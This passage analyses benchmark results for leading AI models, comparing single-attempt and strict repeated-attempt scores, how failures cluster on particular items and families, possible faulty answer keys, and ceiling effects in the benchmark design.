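Repeated attempts do add information if failures cluster on particular items. Two models can both score 97% on single attempts but differ in pass^4. If one always fails the same 3% of items and passes the rest, its pass^4 is also 97%. If the other has a 3% chance of failing each item on each attempt, its pass^4 is 88.5%.

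In the published results, correct answers cluster strongly within families of items. The table compares the top five models' actual scores with the strict scores expected if success on one item in a family were independent of success on the others, which are in the second-to-last column.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^4 if attempts were independent | Actual pass^4 | Family pass^4 if items were independent | Actual family pass^4 |
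|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 89.6% | 95.8% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 87.8% | 95.6% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 87.8% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 is 97.9%, only 0.4 points above its pass^4, so it fails about 11 of the 544 items almost every time and hardly ever fails the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon's pass@4 is 3.2 points above its pass^4, so it is inconsistent on at least 3% of the items.

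This difference in consistency helps separate the two models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.2 points on single attempts, about the same as the combined margin of error of 2.3 points. On the strict measure it leads by 11.9 points, with a combined margin of 7.7. The lead grew by a larger factor than the margin of error, which stretching the scores alone would not explain.

Requiring success on all four items in a family adds much less information. Among the top 12 models, family pass^4 was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than it would be if the four items were independent. When one of these models failed any attempt in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four items. This second step therefore mostly stretches the scale again. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, the strict measure gives the same ranking as pass@1, except that two neighbouring pairs swap places.

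### Whether the failures show unreliability

Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability rarely explains leading models' failures on these tasks, since the models solve almost every family at least once. But a family counts as solved if a model gets one right answer in 16 attempts across four different items, so a model can get full marks on family pass@4 and still be unable to solve three of the four items. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures look more like missing ability on a few specific items than like random slips. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure comes from items that a model failed in all six attempts, and the rest comes from items that it sometimes passed.

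Different models also tend to fail the same item in a family. In families where at least three models failed, the item failed most often accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random item. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same item. The models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that item and 11 attempts at the other three items combined.

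A shared failure can come from a real weakness or a faulty item. Under the strict measure, one wrong answer key gives a correct model a score of zero for the whole family. If 1% of items had wrong keys, spread at random, about 4% of families would be affected. This variant had passed a manual check. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the failures, it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct, so faulty keys probably explain few of them.

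Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, account for 73% of wrong answers. The two-sided filter may have contributed to this, because keeping items that people solve and models fail would tend to favour pictures. Among the original items the researchers considered, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and following procedures, while models showed the reverse.

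Which kinds of questions are difficult also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to low effort, its strict score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. A tester could therefore lower the overall score a great deal by changing this setting, but the drop would come more from mathematics and procedures than from vision.

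A low strict score doesn't mean a model is less reliable than a person. People got 90.8% of attempts right on the original items in the final exam, a lower share than the best models got on the whole exam. If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt and their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so their actual strict score is unknown.

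The strict rule also doesn't prevent a ceiling effect. GPT-5.5, one of the models in the original filter, scores 51.7% on the strict measure, but the best model at launch already scored 92.4%. Requiring more successes in a row wouldn't lower the top scores much. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell by only 0.3 points between one attempt and four, so requiring eight successes would probably lower it by less than another point. Kelly and colleagues recommend continually adding new tasks, including ones that are hard for people, as expectations of models rise.
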